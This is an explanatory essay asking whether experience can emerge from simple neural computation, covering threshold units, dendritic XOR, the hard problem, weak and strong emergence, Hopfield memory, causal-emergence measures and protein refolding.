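# Emergence and consciousness: can experience arise from elementary computation in neurons?

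## What neurons compute and what needs explaining

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses. Each neuron does something fairly simple, and nobody thinks that a single one has a person's experiences. Yet people see colours, taste coffee and feel pain, and drugs or injuries that change neural activity also change these experiences. The problem of emergence and consciousness is whether the interactions of many neurons can give rise to experience, and what someone would have to show to explain how.

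### Experience

"Consciousness" has several meanings, and the problem concerns phenomenal consciousness, or experience for short. Most philosophers use the definition in Nagel's *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974), that an organism has experience if there is "something it is like for the organism" to be that organism. A bat therefore has experience if perceiving by echolocation feels like anything to it. Nagel chose bats because humans lack this sense. A physiologist can learn how a bat's brain compares outgoing shrieks with returning echoes and still have no idea how that perception feels to the bat.

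Experience is different from being awake, since people have vivid experiences in dreams. It is also different from the ability to report it, since a newborn baby may be in pain and be unable to describe it. Intelligence is easier to confuse with experience. The physicist Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, asks how "human intelligence and consciousness" emerge from the brain's neurons and synapses, which combines two questions. An account of how networks of neurons solve problems might not tell us whether solving them feels like anything. Nagel illustrated this with imaginary robots that behave like people but experience nothing. Philosophers dispute whether such robots could exist, but Nagel saw no contradiction in describing them, and concluded that an analysis of behaviour and its causes does not capture everything we mean by experience.

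### The neuron and the threshold unit

A neuron has a cell body, a tree of branches called dendrites, and a long fibre called the axon. The axons of other cells connect to it at junctions called synapses, mostly on the dendrites. A pulse that arrives at a synapse slightly shifts the voltage across the receiving cell's membrane. Excitatory synapses push the voltage towards the threshold at which the cell fires, and inhibitory ones hold it back. These shifts spread towards the cell body and add up. Only if the sum passes the threshold does the cell produce a spike, a pulse lasting about a millisecond that travels down the axon to the next cells.

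McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, turned this account into mathematics. They assumed that a neuron either fires or does not, that a fixed number of excitatory synapses must be active to make it fire, that a single active inhibitory synapse vetoes firing, that the only delay worth counting is the one at the synapse, and that the wiring stays the same. Let time run in steps of one synaptic delay, and let xᵢ be 1 when excitatory input i is active and 0 when it is not. A unit with threshold θ then obeys the rule

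y(t + 1) = 1 if x₁(t) + x₂(t) + … + xₙ(t) ≥ θ and no inhibitory input is active at t; otherwise y(t + 1) = 0.

Later versions usually drop the veto and give each input a weight wᵢ, negative for inhibition, so that the unit fires when w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ. The choice matters little, because McCulloch and Pitts proved that nets with vetoes can do the same things as nets in which inhibition only raises the threshold, apart from differences in timing. People usually mean this summing and comparing with a threshold when they talk about the elementary computation of a neuron.

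A unit with two excitatory inputs and a threshold of 1 computes "or". Raise the threshold to 2 and it computes "and". With one excitatory and one inhibitory input it computes "this and not that". But no single unit computes exclusive-or, the function whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The proof takes four lines, one for each pair of inputs:

- Neither input active, unit silent: θ > 0.
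- Only the first active, unit fires: w₁ ≥ θ.
- Only the second active, unit fires: w₂ ≥ θ.
- Both active, unit silent: w₁ + w₂ < θ.

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ, which is greater than θ because θ is positive, and this contradicts the last line. Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, describes the same obstacle in terms of information. Knowing how the output depends on each input separately is enough to reconstruct an "and" or an "or", but for exclusive-or, neither input alone carries any information about the output.

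Three connected units are enough to compute "exclusive or". Unit A fires when the first input is active and the second is not, unit B fires when the second is active and the first is not, and unit C fires when either A or B fires.

| First input | Second input | A | B | C (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the three units computes exclusive-or, but anyone who knows their thresholds and wiring can work out that the net does. Philosophers call this weak emergence. It also occurs in nets that compute much more complex functions. McCulloch and Pitts showed that nets without loops can compute any logical condition on their present and recent inputs, provided the condition does not require a unit to fire when every input has been silent.

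### How far real neurons exceed the model

The threshold unit treats dendrites as passive wires, but real dendrites contain ion channels that respond to local voltage. Gidon and colleagues recorded from human cortical neurons and found dendrites that respond strongly to moderate input and weakly to strong input. Such a dendrite can compute XOR, which the threshold unit cannot, because either of two inputs alone triggers it but both together silence it. *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* (Li, Sun and Zang, 2026) extends this work with simulations, in which the combined input held the dendrite at a high voltage from which it could not spike. The effect persisted despite changes in synapse position and cell shape, but disappeared when all the inputs arrived at the same instant.

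*What can a neuron compute* (2026) describes a method for tuning the strength and position of synapses in a detailed model of one rat cortical neuron. The tuned model solved exclusive-or, determined whether the number of active inputs out of ten was odd or even, and classified images and sounds much better than a threshold unit did. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (2026) recounts that Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network with five hidden layers, or layers of units between input and output, to imitate one such neuron. The exclusive-or net above has one. When they removed the cell's NMDA receptors, which are synaptic channels whose current depends on the local voltage, a single hidden layer was enough. These results concern what a neuron could do under favourable conditions. The evidence on whether neurons in a living brain work this way is mixed.

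In July 2026 a team led by Attila Losonczy published voltage recordings from the dendrites of hippocampal neurons in mice that were running through virtual environments. According to UT Southwestern's *Dendrites may be key to learning and memory, study suggests* (2026), when the experimenters moved a reward, some dendrites kept their old pattern of activity after the cell bodies had adjusted. In a new environment, some dendrites changed before the cell body did. The neuroscientist Gabrielle Girardeau, interviewed for *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* (Mesa, 2026), cautioned that neurons in this region excite one another so densely that a dendrite's apparent independence might come from the surrounding network. In the sensory cortex of mice, Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues found that voltage rose and fell largely together across the upper dendrites of a cell (*Voltage dynamics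 of cortical dendrites in vivo*, 2026). In awake animals they saw brief local events about three times a minute, none of which triggered a spike at the cell body. The two studies looked at different cells, so both may be right, but together they do not justify the claim that every neuron is a network of independent processors.

Lynn's own results favour the simple model. He predicted each neuron's activity from the activity of other neurons, giving each input its own weight and leaving out interactions between inputs. These models accounted for about 90 per cent of a typical neuron's variability in the mouse hippocampus and visual cortex, and 62 per cent in the roundworm *C. elegans*.

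Dehghani (2026), in *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?*, argues that a cell whose dendrites compute exclusive-or can look like a weighted sum because a neuron's apparent simplicity depends on the resolution at which one observes it, much as the measured length of a coast depends on the ruler. He uses an artificial cell with six inputs, three on each of two branches. It fires with probability 0.06 at rest, and the probability rises by 0.40 for each branch on which all three inputs are active. When all six inputs are observed, their separate effects capture only 55 per cent of the information the inputs carry about firing. With one coarse reading per branch, the figure rises to 96 per cent. With a single reading at the cell body it reaches 100 per cent, trivially, because only one variable remains. By then 85 per cent of the original information has been lost, although the cell's mechanism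 has not changed. Lynn's success with a direct model at the scale of whole cells is therefore compatible with elaborate computation inside them, though it does not show that such computation occurs.

Whether a computation counts as elementary depends on the level of description. A neuron is a single unit in a description of the cortex but a large system in a description of ion channels. The choice of level matters for estimating how much the brain can compute. It matters less for explaining experience, because even if each of a person's neurons contains dozens of smaller units, none of those units is more likely than the neuron to be where that person's experience occurs.

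### Roles, realisers and dependence

A system performs a computation when its workings reliably turn inputs into outputs according to a rule. The net above computes exclusive-or because its output unit fires for exactly the two input pairs that satisfy the rule. A functional role defines a state by its causes and effects. The role of pain, roughly, is to arise from injury and cause withdrawal, complaint and later avoidance. A role's realiser is the physical mechanism that fills it in a given system. Cogs fill the role of adding in an old cash register, and transistors fill it in a new one.

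Many different circuits can fill the same role. McCulloch and Pitts noted that for anything their loop-free nets can compute, an indefinite number of differently wired nets can compute the same thing. Exclusive-or, for example, has a second three-unit solution, in which one unit computes "or", another computes "and", and the output unit fires when the "or" unit excites it, unless the "and" unit inhibits it.

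Computational functionalism is the view that carrying out the right computation is sufficient for experience, whatever physical system carries it out. If it is true, a silicon machine that carried out the same computation as the brain of someone with toothache would feel toothache. Physicalism is the view that everything, including experience, is physical or necessarily fixed by the physical facts. It implies that a perfect physical duplicate of the person with toothache would necessarily feel toothache too. A physicalist need not be a computational functionalist, because the chemistry of neurons might matter as well as the computation.

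Physicalism implies that experience supervenes on the physical, meaning that two systems cannot differ in experience without also differing physically. In the same way, two screens cannot show different pictures if all their pixels match. Supervenience leaves open why the dependence holds. The reason is obvious for pictures and pixels but not for experience, which is why Nagel, who declined to call physicalism false, said that we "do not at present have any conception of how it might be true".

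### The easy problems and the hard problem

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1995) named this difficulty the hard problem. His easy problems are to explain how a system discriminates between stimuli, integrates information, reports its own states, directs attention, controls its behaviour, and switches between sleep and waking. He called them easy because we know what form a solution would take, though he thought the details might take a century or two. Each problem concerns how a system performs a function, and we explain that by specifying a mechanism that performs it. For example, following the exclusive-or net through its four cases explains why it computes exclusive-or, and someone who still asks why has not understood the explanation.

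The hard problem is to explain why functions such as discriminating, integrating and reporting information come with experience. According to Chalmers, someone who grants that a mechanism performs these functions can still ask why it also feels like something, without making a conceptual mistake. Philosophers say there is an explanatory gap between the functions and the experience.

McCulloch and Pitts designed a small net to explain why a cold object that touches the skin for a moment produces a sensation of heat, while longer contact produces only cold. Its "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor was active one step earlier, or if the cold receptor was active three steps earlier but not two steps earlier. Its "cold" neuron fires only if the cold receptor was active for two steps in a row. The net explains why brief and prolonged contact have different effects. But McCulloch and Pitts assumed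 from the start that activity in one neuron goes with felt heat and activity in the other with felt cold, and adding more wiring to the net would not explain why.

The same question arises for more ambitious proposals. Fesce (2020), in *Subjectivity as an Emergent Property of Information Processing by Neuronal Networks*, argues that subjectivity is present in neural processing from the start, because the brain maps each object in relation to the animal's own body, needs and possible actions. This may well explain why a brain represents the world from a point of view. But a guided missile also locates its target relative to itself, and most people doubt that it feels anything. Fesce would need a further argument to get from a self-centred map to experience.

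Chalmers claimed that there is no function for which we can say in advance that explaining it will explain experience. He did not claim that experience has no function, and he allowed that work on a function might one day supply the missing insight. Some researchers reject the hard problem and hold that nothing remains to be explained once the functions are explained; Chalmers named the philosopher Daniel Dennett among them. There is no consensus. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, cite a review that counted more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness, with widely different assumptions about what consciousness is.

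### The possible answers

The physicist John Hopfield shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, in part for a model in which a network of simple units stores memories that no single unit holds. In the slides for his Nobel lecture, *Physics is a point of view*, he called how mind emerges from brain "the deepest question posed by our humanity". His model is a good answer to the part of that question about memory. Mind also includes experience, and there are five main kinds of answer to that part of the question.

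- Experience is deducible from the neural facts. Someone who knew enough about neurons and their interactions, and reasoned well enough, could work out that a brain has experience, as one can work out what the exclusive-or net does.
- Experience is identical with something neural, but nobody could deduce the identity from a neural description alone. Scientists would have to find it by matching experiences with brain states, and the appearance of a gap would come from our having two very different ways of thinking about one thing.
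- Experience depends on extra laws of nature. Psychophysical laws, additional to those of physics, link certain physical states to certain experiences, and consciousness is then strongly emergent: it arises from the parts, but the facts about them do not entail it.
- Experience, or some simple forerunner of it, is already in the parts. Matter has it at the most basic level, and what needs explaining is how brains combine it into the experience of a person.
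- Experience is not what it seems. People are wrong about what their own experience is like, and the task is to explain why they are so firmly convinced that they have something no mechanism could account for.

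## What it means for something to emerge

People often say that experience emerges from the brain, whether they think it is deducible from the neural facts or depends on extra laws of nature. Both groups can say this because "emerge" has at least three senses, only some of which are compatible with physicalism.

### Properties that the parts lack

In the least demanding sense, a property emerges when a whole has it and none of its parts does. In *Emergence*, McKenzie (2025) defines the concept by this novelty. For example, gold is shiny but a gold atom is not, and water is wet but a water molecule is not.

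In this sense, a person's experience emerges if no neuron has it, but so does nearly everything else. Ten 100-gram weights together have a mass of one kilogram, which none of them has alone. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) points out that filing cabinets, decks of cards and exclusive-or gates would also qualify. Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, rejects definitions of this kind for the same reason. McKenzie requires the whole to differ qualitatively from its parts, which presumably excludes the kilogram but still leaves open how the parts produce the difference.

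Emergence may involve little mystery, as temperature shows. A single molecule has no temperature. The temperature of a gas is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its molecules. Rizi (2025) explains in *What is emergence, after all?* that this average is only useful when there are many molecules, because its random fluctuations shrink roughly as 1/√N for N molecules. The fluctuations are about 10 per cent for 100 molecules and about one part in a hundred billion for 10²². Temperature is new at the level of the gas, yet anyone who knew the masses and speeds of the molecules could calculate it.

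### Weak emergence

Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent when it is unexpected, given the principles that govern the parts. Someone who reasoned well enough could still deduce it from those principles. The standard example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead and with eight neighbours. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. Nothing in the rule is about movement, but one pattern of five live cells, the glider, reappears every four steps one cell further along the diagonal, and so travels across the grid until something gets in its way. Few people would expect this from reading the rule, though anyone can check it by applying the rule with pencil and paper.

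*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) gives a stricter definition. A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule for the parts and the external conditions, such as the starting state, but only by simulating the system step by step. Bedau's example is the R pentomino, another pattern of five live cells, which expands irregularly and throws off gliders. He knew of no way to find out whether it grows forever except to run it. (It stops growing after 1,103 steps.) The glider's behaviour, however, repeats every four steps, so arithmetic shows that in a million steps it will have moved 250,000 cells. Its motion is weakly emergent by Chalmers's definition but probably not by Bedau's.

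Chalmers accepts that his definition of weak emergence is partly psychological, since what surprises one person may be obvious to another. Bedau meant his to be about the world. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the philosopher Jessica Wilson's objection that a definition based on what one can derive must really be about knowledge. Bedau answers that his definition depends on whether a derivation shorter than simulation exists, whether or not anyone has found it, and that even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to simulate. Huneman agrees that this kind of incompressibility does not depend on our cognitive abilities. It may be hard to prove in a given case that no shortcut exists, but on both definitions the facts about the parts entail the weakly emergent fact.

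### A memory made of four units

A small version of Hopfield's network shows weak emergence in something closer to a brain. *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics* describes the network as a set of McCulloch–Pitts threshold units with connections running in both directions. Here it is convenient to write a unit's two states as +1 and −1. Each unit's input is a sum of the other units' states, weighted by the connections:

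hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ

The unit takes the value +1 if its input hᵢ is positive and −1 if it is negative. If the input is zero, the unit keeps its current value. The units update one at a time.

Suppose we want four units to store the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1). We set the weight between each pair of units to the product of their values in the pattern. The weights between units 1 and 2 and between units 3 and 4 are then +1, and the other four weights are −1. Units with the same value in the pattern push each other towards the same value, and units with different values push each other towards opposite values.

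Now flip the first unit, so that the network is in the state (−1, +1, −1, −1). The input to the first unit is

(+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) = +3,

and it flips back to +1. The inputs to the other three units are +1, −1 and −1, which match their present values, so they do not move. The network returns to the stored pattern whichever unit updates first.

To explain why this works in general, Hopfield defined an energy, E, as minus the sum of wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs of units. In the stored pattern, each of the six pairs contributes −1, so the energy is −6. After the flip, the three pairs that include the first unit contribute +1 each and cancel the other three, so the energy is 0. When the unit flips back, the energy falls to −6. Each flip caused by a unit's input lowers the energy by twice the size of that input. Since the network has only 16 states, the energy cannot keep falling, and the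 network must come to rest.

| Units matching the stored pattern | Number of states | Energy | What the network does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | −6 | Stays there |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | Returns to the stored pattern |
| 2 | 6 | +2 | Goes either way, depending on which unit updates first |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | Goes to the reversed pattern |
| 0 | 1 | −6 | Stays there |

The last row shows that the reversed pattern (−1, −1, +1, +1) is also a stable memory, although nobody stored it. This happens because reversing both members of a pair leaves their product unchanged, so the two patterns produce the same weights.

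The network can complete a damaged pattern, which no single unit can do, and the pattern is stored in the weights between units. Memory has emerged, although we could deduce each step from the rules for the units. Chalmers lists networks of simple threshold units among his core examples of weak emergence. By Bedau's definition, a network this small would not count as weakly emergent, because the table gives the outcome for most starting states without simulation.

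The same mathematics applies to systems unrelated to memory. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* mentions models of how cells acquire and keep their identity, and of how mixed components assemble themselves into structures. The derivation explains recall as a function, that of completing a partial pattern, but does not address the hard problem.

### Strong emergence

Broad (1925) gave the classic statement of strong emergence in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*. He observed that to predict what a whole will do, we need to know both how its parts behave separately and how those behaviours combine. The second does not follow from the first. For example, two taps that each deliver the same amount of water per minute when run alone may deliver less than twice that amount together if they share a pipe, because each can slow the other.

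Someone who knows how a clock is built and the general laws of mechanics can work out how it must behave, even if they have never seen one. Broad thought that chemical compounds might be different. So far as anyone knew, no general law connected a compound's properties to those of its elements, and the only way to learn the properties of silver chloride was to study samples of it. He called a property of a whole emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of how the parts are arranged in that whole and what properties they have alone and in other wholes.

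Broad held that the emergent properties of a whole depend on its parts in a regular way. Wherever silver and chlorine combine in the right proportions and relations, the result has the properties of silver chloride. He thought this regularity might be an ultimate law of nature, linking a level of organisation to the level below and not following from anything more general.

Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. In his view, a being with unlimited reasoning power that knew all the physical facts could not deduce that anyone was conscious. If it also knew all the facts about consciousness, it could deduce the rest, including chemistry, biology and economics.

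Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic". He also considers it of no use to science, since its defenders kept citing papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry that were mostly about 25 years old by then. He was criticising the philosopher Timothy O'Connor's version, in which the whole has an irreducible power to influence its own parts. Chalmers's version does not require that power, since experience could be a new quality that leaves the behaviour of neurons unchanged. Bedau's worry about getting something from nothing still applies to Chalmers's version, but his complaint about mysterious causes does not.

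### What we cannot deduce and what the parts do not fix

When people say that we cannot deduce a fact about a whole from the facts about its parts, they may mean that we lack the facts or the computing power, as with next month's weather. Or they may mean that no valid deduction exists, so that even a perfect reasoner would fail. Both claims differ from the claim that the parts do not fix the whole.

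One thing fixes another if copying the first also gives us the second. If we copy a Game of Life grid, with its rule and its starting pattern, we get the glider too. The same goes for the network and its memory. A physicalist believes that experience is also like this. A strong emergentist believes that we would also have to copy a psychophysical law, without which a physical duplicate of someone's brain might feel nothing.

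Philosophers express this as a difference in the strength of necessity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, weakly emergent features usually depend on their physical basis with metaphysical necessity, which holds in every possible world. Strongly emergent features depend on it only with nomological necessity, which holds given the laws of nature. Chalmers can therefore agree that experience supervenes on the brain in our world, so duplicating a brain here would duplicate its experience. But he denies that the physical facts alone guarantee that experience.

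| Sense of "emerges" | Deducible from the parts in principle? | Do the physical facts alone fix it? | Compatible with physicalism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parts lack the property | Either | Either | Yes |
| Weak | Yes | Yes, if the parts and their laws are physical | Yes |
| Strong | No | No, it takes extra laws | No |

The "No" in the last row under "fix" does not follow from the "No" beside it. Broad used a test of what we can deduce to identify a feature of the world, and Chalmers likewise argues from the failure of deduction to the need for new laws. A physicalist can reject that step by holding that experience is identical to some brain process, so the neural facts fix it even if nobody can deduce it from them. Anyone who argues for strong emergence therefore needs to show both that the deduction is impossible and that identity does not explain why.

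### How the emergentists lost chemistry

Broad belonged to British emergentism, a tradition usually traced to John Stuart Mill. In 1843 Mill contrasted causes whose effects add up with causes that jointly produce something of a new kind. George Henry Lewes introduced the word "emergent" for the second kind in 1875. Chemical bonding was the tradition's model case, and Broad thought it the most plausible example of emergent behaviour, though he claimed only that nobody yet knew of a general law.

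Physicists found the law almost at once. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London applied the new quantum mechanics, which already accounted for the single hydrogen atom, to two hydrogen nuclei and two electrons. They found that when the electrons have opposite spins, the energy is lowest with the atoms a short distance apart. This is a chemical bond, and they had deduced it from the properties of the parts and a general rule for combining them. Two years later Paul Dirac wrote that physicists now knew the laws behind the whole of chemistry (quoted in Hendry, *The Physicists, the Chemists and the Pragmatics of Explanation*). Dirac added that the equations were usually too complicated to solve, but this practical difficulty doesn't support Broad's claim, which was about what could be deduced in theory.

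The philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued in 1992 that these advances brought British emergentism down. Hilbert and Sartenaer dispute this in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism* (2025). They searched the literature of the period and found no sign that people saw quantum mechanics as a threat to emergentism. Niels Bohr, one of its founders, even held that biology had to accept the existence of life as an inexplicable elementary fact. They argue that the movement declined because philosophers found the idea incoherent or obscurantist. Some critics asked, for example, why anyone should think the laws of motion more deducible than those of chemistry, when we learn both from experience. Hilbert and Sartenaer make a good case about why people abandoned emergentism, but they leave aside whether it was true, so their history does not restore bonding as an example of strong emergence.

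A narrower dispute about chemistry continues over compounds that contain the same atoms in different arrangements, which Scerri discusses in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure*. Acetone and propionaldehyde, which Broad mentioned, both consist of three carbon atoms, six hydrogens and one oxygen. If we list only the particles and the forces between them, quantum mechanics gives the two compounds the same Hamiltonian, the mathematical expression for a system's energy. The Hamiltonian is not enough to determine which structure the atoms have, so chemists normally put in the positions of the nuclei first. This leaves open where molecular structure comes from, but it does not support Broad's claim, because he allowed the person making the deduction to know the arrangement of the parts and said that the deduction would still fail.

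The emergentists assumed that a derivation was impossible because nobody had found one, and people who say that experience is not deducible may be making the same mistake. But Broad had a separate argument about qualities such as red. He was tentative about his view of chemistry, but sure that no mechanical law could connect the motions of particles with something's looking red. His example of ammonia shows the difference. Chemists can now calculate the shape of an ammonia molecule, but Broad also said that nobody could know in advance what ammonia would smell like, and Heitler and London's methods did not affect that claim.

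### Measures of causal emergence

Some researchers have tried to make emergence measurable by comparing descriptions of the same system at different scales. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, summarises the first such theory, which he published with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi in 2013. It uses a quantity called effective information. We put the system into each of its states with equal probability, let it run for one step, and calculate how much the state we chose tells us about the state that results:

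effective information = H(effects) − average H(effects given the cause)

H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice between n equally likely options has log₂ n bits.

Suppose a system has four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, it moves to A, B or C with probability 1/3 each. From D, it always stays at D. If we start it in each state with probability 1/4, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four, so our uncertainty about it is 2 bits. If we know the starting state, the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, for A, B and C, and zero for D, which averages to 3/4 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits. The effective information is the difference, 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

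If we group A, B and C into one state, X, the system stays in whichever state it starts in, X or D. The two effects are equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing the cause removes all of it, so the effective information is 1 bit. Since this is more than the 0.81 bits for the ungrouped description, Hoel and his colleagues say that the grouped description shows causal emergence.

Hoel explains how a less detailed description can score higher by comparing grouping to error correction in a noisy communication channel. The random movement among A, B and C makes no difference at the larger scale, so ignoring it leaves a clearer relation between cause and effect. But part of the gain comes from starting in every state equally often, which gives D a quarter of the trials when there are four states and half when there are two. If we kept D at a quarter after grouping, the effective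 information would be 0.81 bits at both scales and there would be no emergence. Hoel acknowledges that critics have objected to this assumption. He argues that each scale needs its own experiments, and that someone testing a light switch does not weight the results by the number of atoms involved.

*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) treats the 2013 theory as one special case of a broader framework. It describes later work by other researchers, which also requires the large-scale states to predict the small-scale ones to a set accuracy. X would do poorly by that standard, because it leaves A, B and C equally likely.

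The 2025 revision makes two main changes. One concerns the formula. Effective information is the product of two factors:

effective information = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n

Determinism runs from 0 to 1 and is high when each cause has a predictable effect. Degeneracy is high when different causes lead to the same effects. The last factor depends only on the number of states. Hoel drops it and uses determinism minus degeneracy as the score. He also stops looking for a single best scale. Each scale gets credit for what it adds to the score of the scale below. The four-state system then looks like this:

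| Description | Effective information (bits) | Revised score | Contribution of this scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| A and B grouped, C, D | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| A, B and C grouped, D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

In the original theory, only the last row would count as causally relevant, but in the revised one the four individual states still contribute 0.41. Hoel regards this as an improvement because it was awkward to say that a coarse description excluded the causes it summarized.

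The new score also picks up cases that the old one missed. Suppose that A and B each lead to A or B with equal probability, and that C and D each lead to C or D in the same way. Effective information is 1 bit before and after we group the pairs, so the 2013 theory finds no causal emergence. The revised score rises from 0.5 to 1. Hoel shows the same thing with eight states in two blocks of four. He adds that the revised gains do not depend on starting in every state equally often. This holds for the system in the table, where the score still rises from 0.41 to 0.81 if we keep D at a quarter of the trials. The score doubles because we divide the same 0.81 bits by a maximum of 1 instead of 2. A sceptic could reply that the coarse description scores better only because it has fewer possible states.

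Still, *Consilience in Causation* tested more than a dozen measures of causal strength from different fields and found causal emergence with all of them. Effective information was the most conservative measure. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, extended the revised theory to every possible way of grouping a system's states. One example has a source state, two states that form a cycle, and two sink states. These five states can be grouped in 52 ways, only five of which add anything to the score. The largest contribution comes from the grouping most people would choose, into source, cycle and sinks.

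*Reconciling emergences*, by Rosas and colleagues, asks whether a large-scale feature predicts the system's future in a way that the parts, taken separately, do not. Imagine two units, each on or off. At every step a single coin toss decides whether both flip or neither does. The current state of one unit predicts neither its own next state nor whether the two will match. But if they match now, they will match at every later step. Rosas and colleagues use the term causal decoupling for cases like this, where the feature predicts its own future but not that of any individual part, and downward causation for cases where a feature does predict individual parts. They applied their method to the Game of Life, a model of flocking birds and electrical recordings from the brain. Hoel objects that such measures depend on how much a system happens to vary while we observe it, whereas causation should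 not. This objection matters more if the aim is to find causes than if it is to find useful predictors.

In all of these toy examples, someone who knew the fine-grained description could calculate everything about the coarse one. Even downward causation, as Rosas and colleagues define it, is a statistical relation that the parts and their joint behaviour produce. The measures therefore describe kinds of weak emergence, and they do not by themselves imply experience. The system in the table, which goes from 0.81 bits to 1, consists of only four states and a random number generator, and one of Hoel's own illustrations of large-scale causation is a thermostat. Integrated information theory, which explains consciousness in terms of causal structure, uses related measures but relies on its own postulates to connect that structure to experience.

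### Whether "it emerges" explains anything

A well-known complaint is that calling something emergent explains nothing. In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that "emergence" applies to everything larger than a quark, and that learning that intelligence is an emergent phenomenon doesn't let anyone make new predictions. He suggests replacing the word with "magic" and asking whether we learn any less from the sentence. He accepts the verb, as in saying that chemistry emerges from the interactions of atoms, provided that a specific model follows.

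The four-unit network passes this test. If we say that memory emerges from it and give the weights, anyone can predict that the network will repair one flipped unit and that flipping three will send it to the reversed pattern. The claim that consciousness emerges from the interactions of neurons fails the test because, on its own, it does not help explain why activity in some parts of the brain should go with experience but activity in others should not, or why a particular pattern should feel like pain rather than the taste of coffee.

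Defenders of the word reply that it was never meant to be an explanation by itself. *Is Emergence Magic?* accuses Yudkowsky of attacking confused versions of the idea and ignoring its leading proponents, such as Bedau, who gives a definition and examples with explicit rules. On this view, calling something emergent classifies its explanation. If we say that a beehive's organisation is emergent, we mean that it comes from many bees responding to local conditions, not from a queen giving orders. Similarly, if we say that experience emerges from neurons, we rule out a single conscious cell, or a soul that acts on the brain from outside.

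The reply is fair, but anyone who makes it grants most of Yudkowsky's point. A classification only helps us know what kind of explanation to look for. Calling experience "emergent" doesn't do even that unless we specify which kind of emergence we mean, because weak emergence calls for a derivation and strong emergence for a new law. Those who say that experience weakly emerges from neurons must hold that there is a derivation like the one for the four-unit network, and no proposed derivation has yet won general acceptance.

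## How molecular parts explain biological structure

Biologists accept many explanations of a whole in terms of its parts. Three of these, for an enzyme, a virus and a bacterium, show what researchers had to do to convince others that the parts were enough to explain the whole. Nobody calculated any of the three results from fundamental physics alone, so they also show how much researchers can take for granted when they explain something "from first principles".

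### A protein that refolds

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of about twenty kinds, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and most work only when folded. In the 1950s, the biochemist Christian Anfinsen set out to learn why a chain folds into one shape and not another. He chose ribonuclease, a cow pancreas enzyme that cuts up RNA, partly because a Chicago meat packer could supply plenty of it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Protein Folding and the Thermodynamic Hypothesis, 1950-1962*.

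Ribonuclease has 124 amino acids. Eight of them are cysteines, whose sulphur atoms can join in pairs to form disulfide bonds, and the working enzyme has four such bonds. The first cysteine can pair with any of seven others, the next free one with any of the remaining five, and the next with any of three, which leaves the last two to pair with each other. This gives 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105 possible pairings, only one of which is the natural one.

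In his Nobel lecture, *Studies on the Principles that Govern the Folding of Protein Chains*, Anfinsen (1972) describes the experiment that gave him "particular satisfaction". His group unfolded the enzyme in concentrated urea and broke all four disulfide bonds, then let the bonds re-form while the urea kept the chain unfolded. This produced a scrambled mixture of many or all of the 105 possible pairings, with about 1 per cent of the normal activity. If every pairing were equally likely and only the natural one worked, we would expect 1/105 of the normal activity, or 0.95 per cent.

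Next they removed the urea and added a little mercaptoethanol, a chemical that lets disulfide bonds break and form again. Over several hours, the mixture turned into a single product that they could not distinguish from natural ribonuclease. Mercaptoethanol does not determine which cysteines pair, so the chain and its surroundings must have determined the correct pairing.

Anfinsen explained this with free energy, the quantity that falls in any spontaneous change at constant temperature and pressure:

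G = H − TS

H is, roughly, the energy of the bonds and attractions, T is the temperature, and S is the entropy, which is larger the more arrangements the molecules can take. A chain loses entropy when it folds, but its parts attract one another, and its oily amino acids move to the inside, which frees the water molecules that had been lined up around them. Anfinsen proposed that a protein's natural structure is the one that gives the lowest free energy for the whole system, including the surrounding solution. Badly placed disulfide bonds keep breaking and re-forming until no exchange lowers the free energy further. Similarly, each flip in the four-unit memory network lowers the network's energy until its units stop flipping.

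The free energy difference also determines how many molecules are folded at any time. *Beyond Misfolding* gives the standard relation, in which N is the concentration of folded molecules, D that of unfolded ones and R the gas constant:

ΔG = −RT ln(N/D)

If a molecule's folded state is 17 kilojoules per mole lower in free energy than its unfolded state, about a thousand molecules are folded for each unfolded one at 25 °C.

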